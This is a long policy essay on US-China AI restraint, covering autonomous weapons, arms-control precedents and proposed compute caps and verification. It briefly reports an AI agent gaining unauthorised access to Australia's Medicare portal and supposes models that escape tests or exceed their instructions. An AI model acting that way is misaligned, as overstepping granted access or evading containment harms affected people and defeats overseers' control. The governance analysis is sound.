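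The November 2026 understanding is broader but much less certain. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI" (superintelligence, in the administration's broad sense). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's account was more general. According to Rediff, the Chinese news agency reported that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The words Rediff quotes do not mention weapons or military decisions.

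Even Bessent's version is unclear about which decisions it covers. He first spoke of *any* military decision, then twice of *major* actions or operations. Under the narrower wording, a general could order an attack and let thousands of drones choose their own targets, because a human had launched the operation. Even a single drone picking out one truck might break the agreement under the broader wording. Until the two governments publish a common text, neither can easily accuse the other of violating the agreement.

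### Does restraint cost battles?

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence that human control can be a military handicap. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, which the enemy can jam. Drones often lose contact just before impact, when they fly low and close to enemy jammers. If the drone can follow the target by itself over the last stretch, jamming no longer stops the attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, an army that refused to use it would need several times as many drones and pilots for the same result.

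The speed and size of an attack also affect whether a person can approve each shot. Since the 1980s, warships have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Large drone attacks create a similar problem on land. Suppose 1,000 drones arrive within ten minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to approve each shot. The defender would need 34 people doing nothing else. A large base might be able to spare them, but a small unit at the front could not. An army could cut the approval time to two seconds, but the approval would then mean very little.

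Most of these advantages do not require the weapons that the ICRC wants to ban, which are autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would restrict the rest. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal. So could a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has chosen, because a human still selects the target. How much military advantage a state gives up therefore depends on which step a human has to control. Ukraine would lose far less if a person had to choose the target than if a person had to steer the drone until it hits.

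Ukraine's diplomacy supports this distinction. Although Ukraine is fighting a larger opponent under heavy jamming, it was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the November conference, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It may have hoped to please European allies or expected Russia to block the protocol anyway. But it would probably have hesitated if it had thought the proposed rules would take away its best drones.

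Engineers have also found ways round jamming that keep the pilot in control. Both armies use drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it is not a complete substitute.

It is unclear how much further autonomy has already gone. ICRC describes autonomous weapons as a present reality, and activists say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few places, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). But experts cited by IBTimes UK say there is no evidence yet that anyone uses *fully* autonomous lethal weapons. They disagree partly over definitions and partly because it is hard to tell from film or wreckage whether a person approved the attack. A state that secretly drops human approval may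 therefore never be caught.

### When autonomy harms its user

A weapon that attacks the wrong targets wastes ammunition and can kill its owner's soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Human supervision did not prevent these mistakes. The crews had only seconds to judge whether to trust the system, and little independent information.

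When targets are rare, mistakes make up a larger share of an autonomous weapon's attacks. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 belong to the enemy. An autonomous drone system recognises 90 percent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly identifies 5 percent of the others as enemies. It would attack 45 enemy vehicles and about 48 civilian or friendly ones, so more than half of its attacks would be mistakes. If operators reviewed each target and rejected 80 percent of the mistakes and 10 percent of the correct targets, the system would attack about 40 enemy vehicles and 10 others. Human review would spare about 38 civilian or friendly vehicles, while about five more enemy vehicles would escape attack.

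An enemy would also try to deceive the system with decoys and disguises. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the technology does not understand context as people do and that the danger of misidentifying targets is "incredibly high" (quoted in IBTimes UK). The ICRC campaigns for limits, but commanders also have reason to worry, because they want to know what a weapon will do before they deploy it. This is partly why the Pentagon requires tests under realistic conditions.

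Human review can make an army more effective if the reviewer has enough time and information. It is most useful in a town or on a confused front line. In open sea, where nearly every fast-approaching object is a threat, it adds little and the delay may be fatal. A government that restricts autonomous weapons where many civilians live therefore gives up less military power than one that applies the same rule to missile defence.

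### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Autonomous drones fit the second condition well, because a swarm that can stop an invasion can often support one too. Whether they fit the first is less certain, since cheap drones have made it very dangerous for troops in Ukraine to advance.

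The American targeting doctrine shows how the dilemma works. It cites rivals' advances in AI as a reason the United States may need fully autonomous systems. Chinese planners who read this have a reason to develop such systems sooner, and their work will then confirm the Pentagon's fears. This cycle can continue even if neither side wants a war or prefers autonomous weapons.

Speed adds the danger of *unintended escalation*, in which a conflict grows beyond what either government wanted. Two opposing systems could misread each other's movements and return fire before either government knew what had happened. The 2025 UN resolution lists miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns. In a RAND war game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The game shows how this could happen, but a single game with invented events is weak evidence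 about how often it would.

Here, unlike in RAND's model of the race to AGI, one side's caution can help even if the other side does nothing. Suppose two armies face each other, and each has a system that returns fire automatically and has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of mistaking something harmless for an attack. The chance of at least one accidental exchange within a year is about 52 percent. If both armies add a human check that catches nine out of ten false alarms, it falls to 7 percent. If only one of them does so, it falls to 33 percent. (These numbers are invented, and real false alarms would cluster in a crisis, when people are also more likely to approve a mistaken shot.)

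Only the army that adds the check responds more slowly to a real attack, but both sides benefit from the lower risk of an accident. A government would therefore accept a check unilaterally if a few extra seconds hardly affected its defence, but would want the other side to do the same if those seconds could lose it a battle. The decision to use nuclear weapons is the clearest case for acting alone. A state whose missile submarines can survive a first strike does not need a machine to retaliate within seconds, so it loses little by leaving the decision to a person. Front-line air defence is the hardest case, and a general promise about "major" operations would not cover it.

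## What do earlier treaties show about uneven restraint?

Governments faced uneven restraint long before AI. Over the past century, one state gave up a weapon before its rival did, treaties set different limits for different members, and some states stayed outside agreements that bound their neighbours. The results ranged from near-universal compliance to a secret weapons programme that violated a treaty for almost two decades.

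### Biological weapons: one side gives up first

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. His officials expected to lose little, because germs act slowly and unpredictably and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. American research could also have shown poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

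Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons that July, and Nixon endorsed its principles in his announcement. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. Historians disagree about whether the draft provided for inspections, but the final treaty doesn't. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

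At the end of 1971, just before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. According to Leitenberg, it had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

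Outsiders had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists could not disprove this until the 1990s. The decisive evidence came from the director of a Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Even then, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 without success. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

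American officials had also undermined their government's message through a double agent, who told Soviet intelligence after 1969 that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas thought such false stories might have led to a much larger Soviet anthrax programme. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both can be true, since the stories could have enlarged one part of the Soviet programme without causing the whole.

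The Soviet violation did little damage to American security. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the danger fell mainly on Europe and China. Nixon's decision made sense because it did not depend on Soviet honesty, but it failed to get the Soviet Union to disarm too.

### The Washington Naval Treaty: unequal limits

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their *capital ships*, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They also agreed to scrap dozens of ships and build almost no new capital ships for ten years.

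Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegation and knew Japan would settle for 60. The ratio was less unfavourable to Japan than it looked. If the United States kept half its capital ships in the Atlantic, it would have 262,500 tons in the Pacific, less than Japan's total. Article 19 also stopped the United States from fortifying bases in the Philippines and Guam. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because a building race against a much richer country would have left Japan further behind.

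Governments mostly kept to the Washington Naval Treaty's limits on capital ships, which take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch. A ship's size was harder to check, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded their limit of 10,000 tons. The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build more of them until a second treaty in 1930. The first treaty also let navies turn some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which later proved more important than battleships. Two of the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, were built on the hulls of capital ships that the treaty had stopped Japan from completing.

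By the 1930s, officers who considered the ratio humiliating had gained power in Tokyo. Japan demanded equality, gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. It then built the world's largest battleships and kept their size secret. The United States had lost part of its advantage by choice, since it had not built all the ships the treaty allowed.

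The Washington Naval Treaty's unequal limits lasted as long as Japan, the weaker side, preferred them to an open arms race. They restrained the naval powers for about fourteen years, but the treaty couldn't adjust when Japan's government and ambitions changed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: two classes of member

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

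In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine are known or believed to have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, because many countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, already had American protection. Going without one was less risky for them than for a state with a dangerous rival and no such ally.

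Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia attacked it twenty years later. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it. But a state considering restraint today will notice that the promise did not stop Russia from attacking.

Inspectors at first focused on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. An additional protocol, agreed in 1997, gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, but only in states that accept it. North Korea joined the treaty, hid material from inspectors, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

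Offering civilian nuclear technology was itself risky. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales, and later refused most nuclear trade with states that did not accept full inspections. But a state outside the treaty can escape these restrictions if it is valuable enough. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had become an important partner of the United States.

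### The Montreal Protocol: penalties for outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country benefits from the ozone layer, even those that do nothing to protect it, so each had a reason to leave the cuts to others. Factories could also have moved to countries that stayed outside the treaty.

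Article 4 made staying outside the treaty unattractive. Members had to stop importing the restricted chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties and buying products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside would have lost supplies and customers, but it could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

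The treaty also gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund to cover those countries' extra costs. Every UN member state eventually joined. It is impossible to say how much the trade threat contributed, because the money also helped and chemical companies had developed substitutes they wanted to sell. The first substitutes had faults (many are powerful greenhouse gases), but they made the ban cheap enough to accept.

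Cheating still occurred. Smugglers sold CFCs illegally in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that air measurements showed emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, scientists could estimate global emissions without inspectors first having to find the factories.

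### Landmines: restraint beside an unbound neighbour

Campaigners for a landmine ban first tried the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but negotiations there produced only modest limits because of the consensus rule that now slows talks on autonomous weapons. Canada then invited willing governments to work on a treaty outside the convention, and 122 countries signed the resulting Ottawa Treaty in December 1997, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, Russia and China never joined.

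The mine ban covers mines that a person sets off, but allows those that only a vehicle sets off. UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* commits members "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep the banned mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and report on them annually. If a member suspects cheating and gets no satisfactory answer, a majority of members can send up to nine experts at 72 hours' notice. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines.

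Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Several of its neighbours joined anyway, but reconsidered after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025, the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, recommended leaving. The ministers wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their armies, and promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, cited his country's long border with Russia as a reason to leave too.

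Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the UN, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*. The Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. But a state that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the fighting stops. This rule keeps members from dropping the ban when it matters most, but it also gives a threatened state a reason to leave before a war begins. Ukraine has declared the treaty "suspended", which the UN and legal experts say is impossible, according to Global Rift.

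States that leave the treaty do not get their mines back at once. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015, and The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Finland plans to start producing another million in 2028. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Its border is about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is more than 1,300, so Russia poses a different problem for each country.

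The ban still has 162 members after these exits, and Lebanon recently joined during a conflict. But its reach was always limited. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, accounted for just over half of these casualties, based on national figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

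### Why some limits lasted

| Agreement | Could others see violations? | Did restraint cost much? | Did outsiders pay? | Were there substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Barely, until a defector spoke | Little for the United States | No | Nuclear weapons |
| Naval | The number of battleships, yes; their size, less well | Little at first; Japan later thought it did | No | Cruisers and carriers |
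| Nuclear | Often at declared sites, less often elsewhere | Little for states with a nuclear-armed ally, potentially much for others | Yes, but with exceptions | Allied protection, civilian nuclear power |
| Ozone | Yes, by measuring the air | Little | Yes, in lost trade | Replacement chemicals |
| Landmines | Often once armies used them | Little in peacetime; much, in the view of Russia's neighbours | Mostly in reputation | Vehicle mines and other weapons, in part |

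The ozone agreement did best and had the most favourable answer in every column. It is a good model, but nobody can tell which of its advantages mattered most. The landmine and naval cases help a little with that question, because members left even though outsiders could see much of what they did. Being able to detect cheating doesn't keep a state in an agreement it has come to regard as dangerous.

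Japan, North Korea and the five European states all left after their governments decided that the limits threatened their security or status. Some had much better reasons than others, but all had earlier found the bargain acceptable. An agreement therefore has to remain worthwhile to a member even when its government changes or its neighbour becomes more threatening. The Soviet Union, by contrast, never intended to give anything up and could pretend to comply under the treaty.

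Five agreements are too few to prove any of this, and each had causes that the table leaves out. They are more useful for finding the weak points in a proposed AI agreement than for predicting whether one would succeed.

### Where AI fits these precedents

AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one important way. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, whereas a state could develop biological weapons in ordinary-looking laboratories with modest equipment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would track those chips. It would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms could produce dangerous models with less computing power. The Biological Weapons Convention left research legal, so a government could disguise a weapons project as permitted research. A similar gap in an AI treaty might be worse, since one new training method could weaken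 every limit on computing power. But a ban on research is hard to check without interviews and informers, as the Soviet defector showed.

Chips also resemble the material that nuclear inspectors count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors look for missing kilograms. But a thief can copy a trained model and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and the copies can easily be copied again. An inspection system for AI could therefore do much to control the training of new models, but much less to recover models that had already spread.

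The nuclear treaty depends on a line between civilian and military use. Power stations usually run on uranium that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the type that splits easily, whereas a weapon typically needs about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. No such measurement distinguishes a model used to find and repair software flaws from one used to find and attack them. An agreement that promised states civilian AI in return for restraint, as the nuclear treaty does with reactors, might therefore give them military AI as well.

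This overlap also makes restraint a greater sacrifice. Nixon gave up a weapon with no commercial use, but a government that stopped all frontier development alone would give up models that both companies and armies want. Nixon's example fits narrower promises better, such as keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Trade penalties like those in the ozone treaty could work for chips, which pass through factories and ports, but would work poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Proposals for AI trade clubs copy the threat in Article 4, but they would lack something that helped the ozone treaty, a replacement that companies were eager to sell. Specialised systems for medicine or weather forecasting might supply some of the benefits of more general AI at lower risk, though they wouldn't give a government the military or economic lead that makes superintelligence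 tempting.

The naval treaty is the closest precedent for a limit on training compute, because both restrict something large and countable. Such limits can also miss what becomes important next, as happened with cruisers and carriers. Scher and colleagues warn that a model trained with a fixed amount of computing power becomes more capable as methods improve. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, then after five years a model trained within an unchanged limit could match one that takes 32 times as much computing power today. The naval powers waited eight years to extend their limits to cruisers. An AI agreement that moved as slowly would probably fail, so its members would need a way to lower the limit without negotiating a new treaty each time.

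Fast progress also means that a notice period for leaving a treaty protects the remaining members less. Japan's two years of notice gave other navies time to start building, and a battleship took about two years or longer to finish. A six-month notice period like the landmine treaty's would last about as long as the whole American lead in AI. A state that kept its chips and engineers could resume training almost as soon as the notice period ended, and one that had prepared in secret could resume much faster than the others. A longer notice period would help honest members, but a state that felt as threatened as Finland did might refuse to join. Monitored chips in known places would ease this problem, because the other members could at least see a departing state switch them back to training.

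## What limits have been proposed, and how could compliance be checked?

Proposed limits range from requiring governments to warn each other about accidents to banning superintelligence. Common safety tests, bans on particular uses of AI and caps on training compute fall in between. Lighter limits are easier to accept because they place little burden on developers and reveal few secrets, but they leave most of the danger in place. Heavier limits need more intrusive checks. A cap on training compute, for example, means little unless other countries can find out what happens inside a country's data centres.

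### Warnings about accidents

Under *incident notification*, a government promises to tell another when an AI system has caused or might cause serious harm across the border. This restricts no AI activity, and two countries are enough to start. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this purpose.

The US and China would still have to decide which AI incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger for a report is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal would have met Triolo's criterion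 but probably not Chan's.

A government would break its promise if it knew of an incident and stayed silent, but it may not know. Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. California has such a rule, but the United States as a whole does not, and China's measures on generative AI don't include one. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented. A government that depends on companies for information could therefore miss a deadline through no fault of its own, and its rival might not believe the explanation.

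### Common tests

Under a shared testing standard, developers in both countries would check new models for the same dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer would violate the standard if it released a model that it had not tested or that had failed the tests.

The governments would have to agree on who does the testing. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China relies on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Unlike Amodei, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. The two governments might therefore find it easier to agree on a test than on who should run it, and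 each could let its own institutions do so.

Each side would then have to trust the other's results, but Beijing would have to take more on trust than Washington. Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models, so Americans could repeat the tests on them. Chinese testers could not repeat tests that use the parameters of closed American models unless American companies gave them some access.

### Red lines or graded responses?

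A *red line* forbids a particular use or behaviour, regardless of the model. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed several for military AI. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

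The United States and China could agree on these rules between themselves, but violations would be hard to prove. The victim of a cyberattack can see the damage but can't tell whether a person ordered it or an AI system malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under someone else's control. For this reason, Jiang also wants a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for very different levels of autonomy.

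Liu Chong, a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute with links to China's Ministry of State Security, doubts that fixed red lines suit such a fast-moving technology. According to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, Liu thinks a clear boundary between safe and dangerous AI is difficult to set. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the level of response as the risk changes. His proposal appeared at the end of September 2026, just after a summit between Trump and Xi.

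The two countries would begin with a common vocabulary, agreeing on how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow down or stop training. Liu says they need not adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology and model parameters. He also wants this cooperation to continue even if their technological rivalry gets worse.

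As a hypothetical example, two countries might agree on a scale of graded responses. If a model learned to break into well-protected computers, its developer would have to inform its own government. If the model escaped from a test, the developer would stop similar tests and the two governments would exchange technical details. If models of that kind kept escaping, both countries would stop training them. Failing to take the agreed step would be a violation.

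Tiered limits would spare governments from having to guess years ahead which abilities will be dangerous. But governments would argue about which level applied, and the country whose developer had caused the problem would have a reason to choose the lower one. A fixed limit leaves less room for dispute. It makes more sense for nuclear command systems than for training, because the danger of letting AI launch an attack does not depend on the latest model, while the danger from training changes with each generation.

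Li Yan, also at CICIR, is more favourable to fixed limits. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li suggests a multilateral framework that would "cap" the intensity of competition or draw red lines. Li also wants the two countries to notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. Neither researcher is announcing government policy, but Liu's question about when to stop training is notable because Beijing had rejected American calls to slow AI development two weeks earlier (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

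### A cap on training compute

A cap on training compute limits the number of operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Compute is a cruder measure, but a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it. Every state with enough chips for a large training run would have to accept the cap, or developers could train their models in a state that had not.

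*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an early draft of a treaty that would ban civilian and military AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of training compute. Developers training systems with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules, which could include security measures, outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities.

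Under Miotti's proposal, each state would need a tested plan for halting a training run before it crossed the limit, or immediately afterwards. The members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. They would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith on outside investigations and an international agency. Miotti therefore left most of the verification system to later negotiations. If the members never agreed on an agency, each would have to rely mainly on the others' declarations.

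### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI kept the same cap but added a detailed system for enforcing it. Their draft is also a moratorium, because its first article forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means". It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, without requiring proof of what the developer intended.

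| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | No separate limit | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Supervised training | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, under national rules | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, with international approval |
| Use of existing models above the cap | Banned | Allowed |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | Monitored sites for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
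| Research on better training methods | No general ban | Restricted |
| Governing body | Conference of members, then a new agency | Council of the United States and China |

The cap is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, used about three times the cap. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave room for better training methods. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it in mid-2025. The proposal would let people keep using them, partly because many were open-weight models that could not be recalled.

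Before a training run in the supervised range, a developer would have to submit its code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the agreement's technical body could order a pause.

The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This process would be much faster than that of the naval powers, whose delay over cruisers lasted eight years.

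Unmonitored clusters would be limited to the computing capacity of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Its owner could do small projects without supervision, but a banned training run would be impractical.

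States would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a list of them. They would then update the list at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were. Private owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work.

The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would cover methods for training a model across many small sites, designs for faster AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Researchers could still develop specialised systems for medicine, materials or climate science, and the technical body could exempt projects such as self-driving cars from the cap. Each state would need an agency to advise researchers and punish violations.

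### Adoption in stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to accept all this. They describe a possible path in six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and begin research on verification.
2. They exchange confidential information on their most consequential AI systems and data centres each year, and announce major training runs in advance.
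3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to check compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other states join.
5. Researchers and governments use the halt to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence with the solutions they have found.

The draft therefore proposes a long moratorium rather than a permanent ban. Before lifting it, governments might require several years of success in alignment research, strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. The draft's first two stages resemble the lighter proposals, so governments could adopt those stages without committing to the rest.

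China's position makes the later stages doubtful. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI and says that no country can find effective solutions alone. A two-member council fits poorly with that position, though it would give China as much formal power as the United States. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down. Chinese officials may therefore come to share MIRI's fear without accepting its proposal.

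### Objections to a long halt

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would delay the benefits of more capable AI, and they expect the agreement to hurt industry and financial markets and end the American lead. But they argue that people would keep today's models, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is a far greater risk than governments accept from other technologies, such as nuclear power.

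Whether the reply succeeds depends on how long the halt lasts and how far ahead one looks. In the earlier example of equal benefits every year for a hundred years, a 20-year halt would lose 20 percent of the total, which is too much to give up to remove a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If the benefits lasted a thousand years, the same halt would lose only 2 percent and would be worthwhile. Extinction would also destroy much besides the benefits of AI, which strengthens the case for a halt.

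Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last more than five years, because nobody knows how much time alignment research will take, though they admit that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the research. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, and that researchers might not be able to trust them.

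Scher and colleagues propose limits on research, which they call "normally a bad idea," because they argue that a compute cap would fail without them. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computing by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

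This argument explains why a fixed cap would weaken, but it doesn't establish that a research ban would work, because a new idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The draft's best answer is that most researchers want to obey the law and have a career, so a ban on funding and publishing dangerous work would slow it considerably even if some continued in secret. The agreement would also be less useful if an entirely different kind of AI needed few chips.

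Authoritarian governments could also use the agreement to control people, because they would know where all the large computers were and could question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and transparency as safeguards.

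Their comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near and someone can control it. If it is distant, people would live under the new surveillance for years without it preventing a dictatorship. The safeguards would also be weakest in the countries that most need them. An American court might stop officials from using chip inspections to watch political opponents, but a Chinese researcher would have little protection against the same abuse. The draft would require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would help those who manage to leave.

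### Finding the chips

Verification would begin with counting AI chips. Suppose a state declares data centres containing 500,000 of them. Inspectors would first compare the declaration with the records of chip makers, server companies and distributors. If those records showed deliveries of 560,000 chips, the state would have to account for the missing 60,000, for example with evidence that it had resold or scrapped them.

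According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, because outsiders would need access to its factories too.

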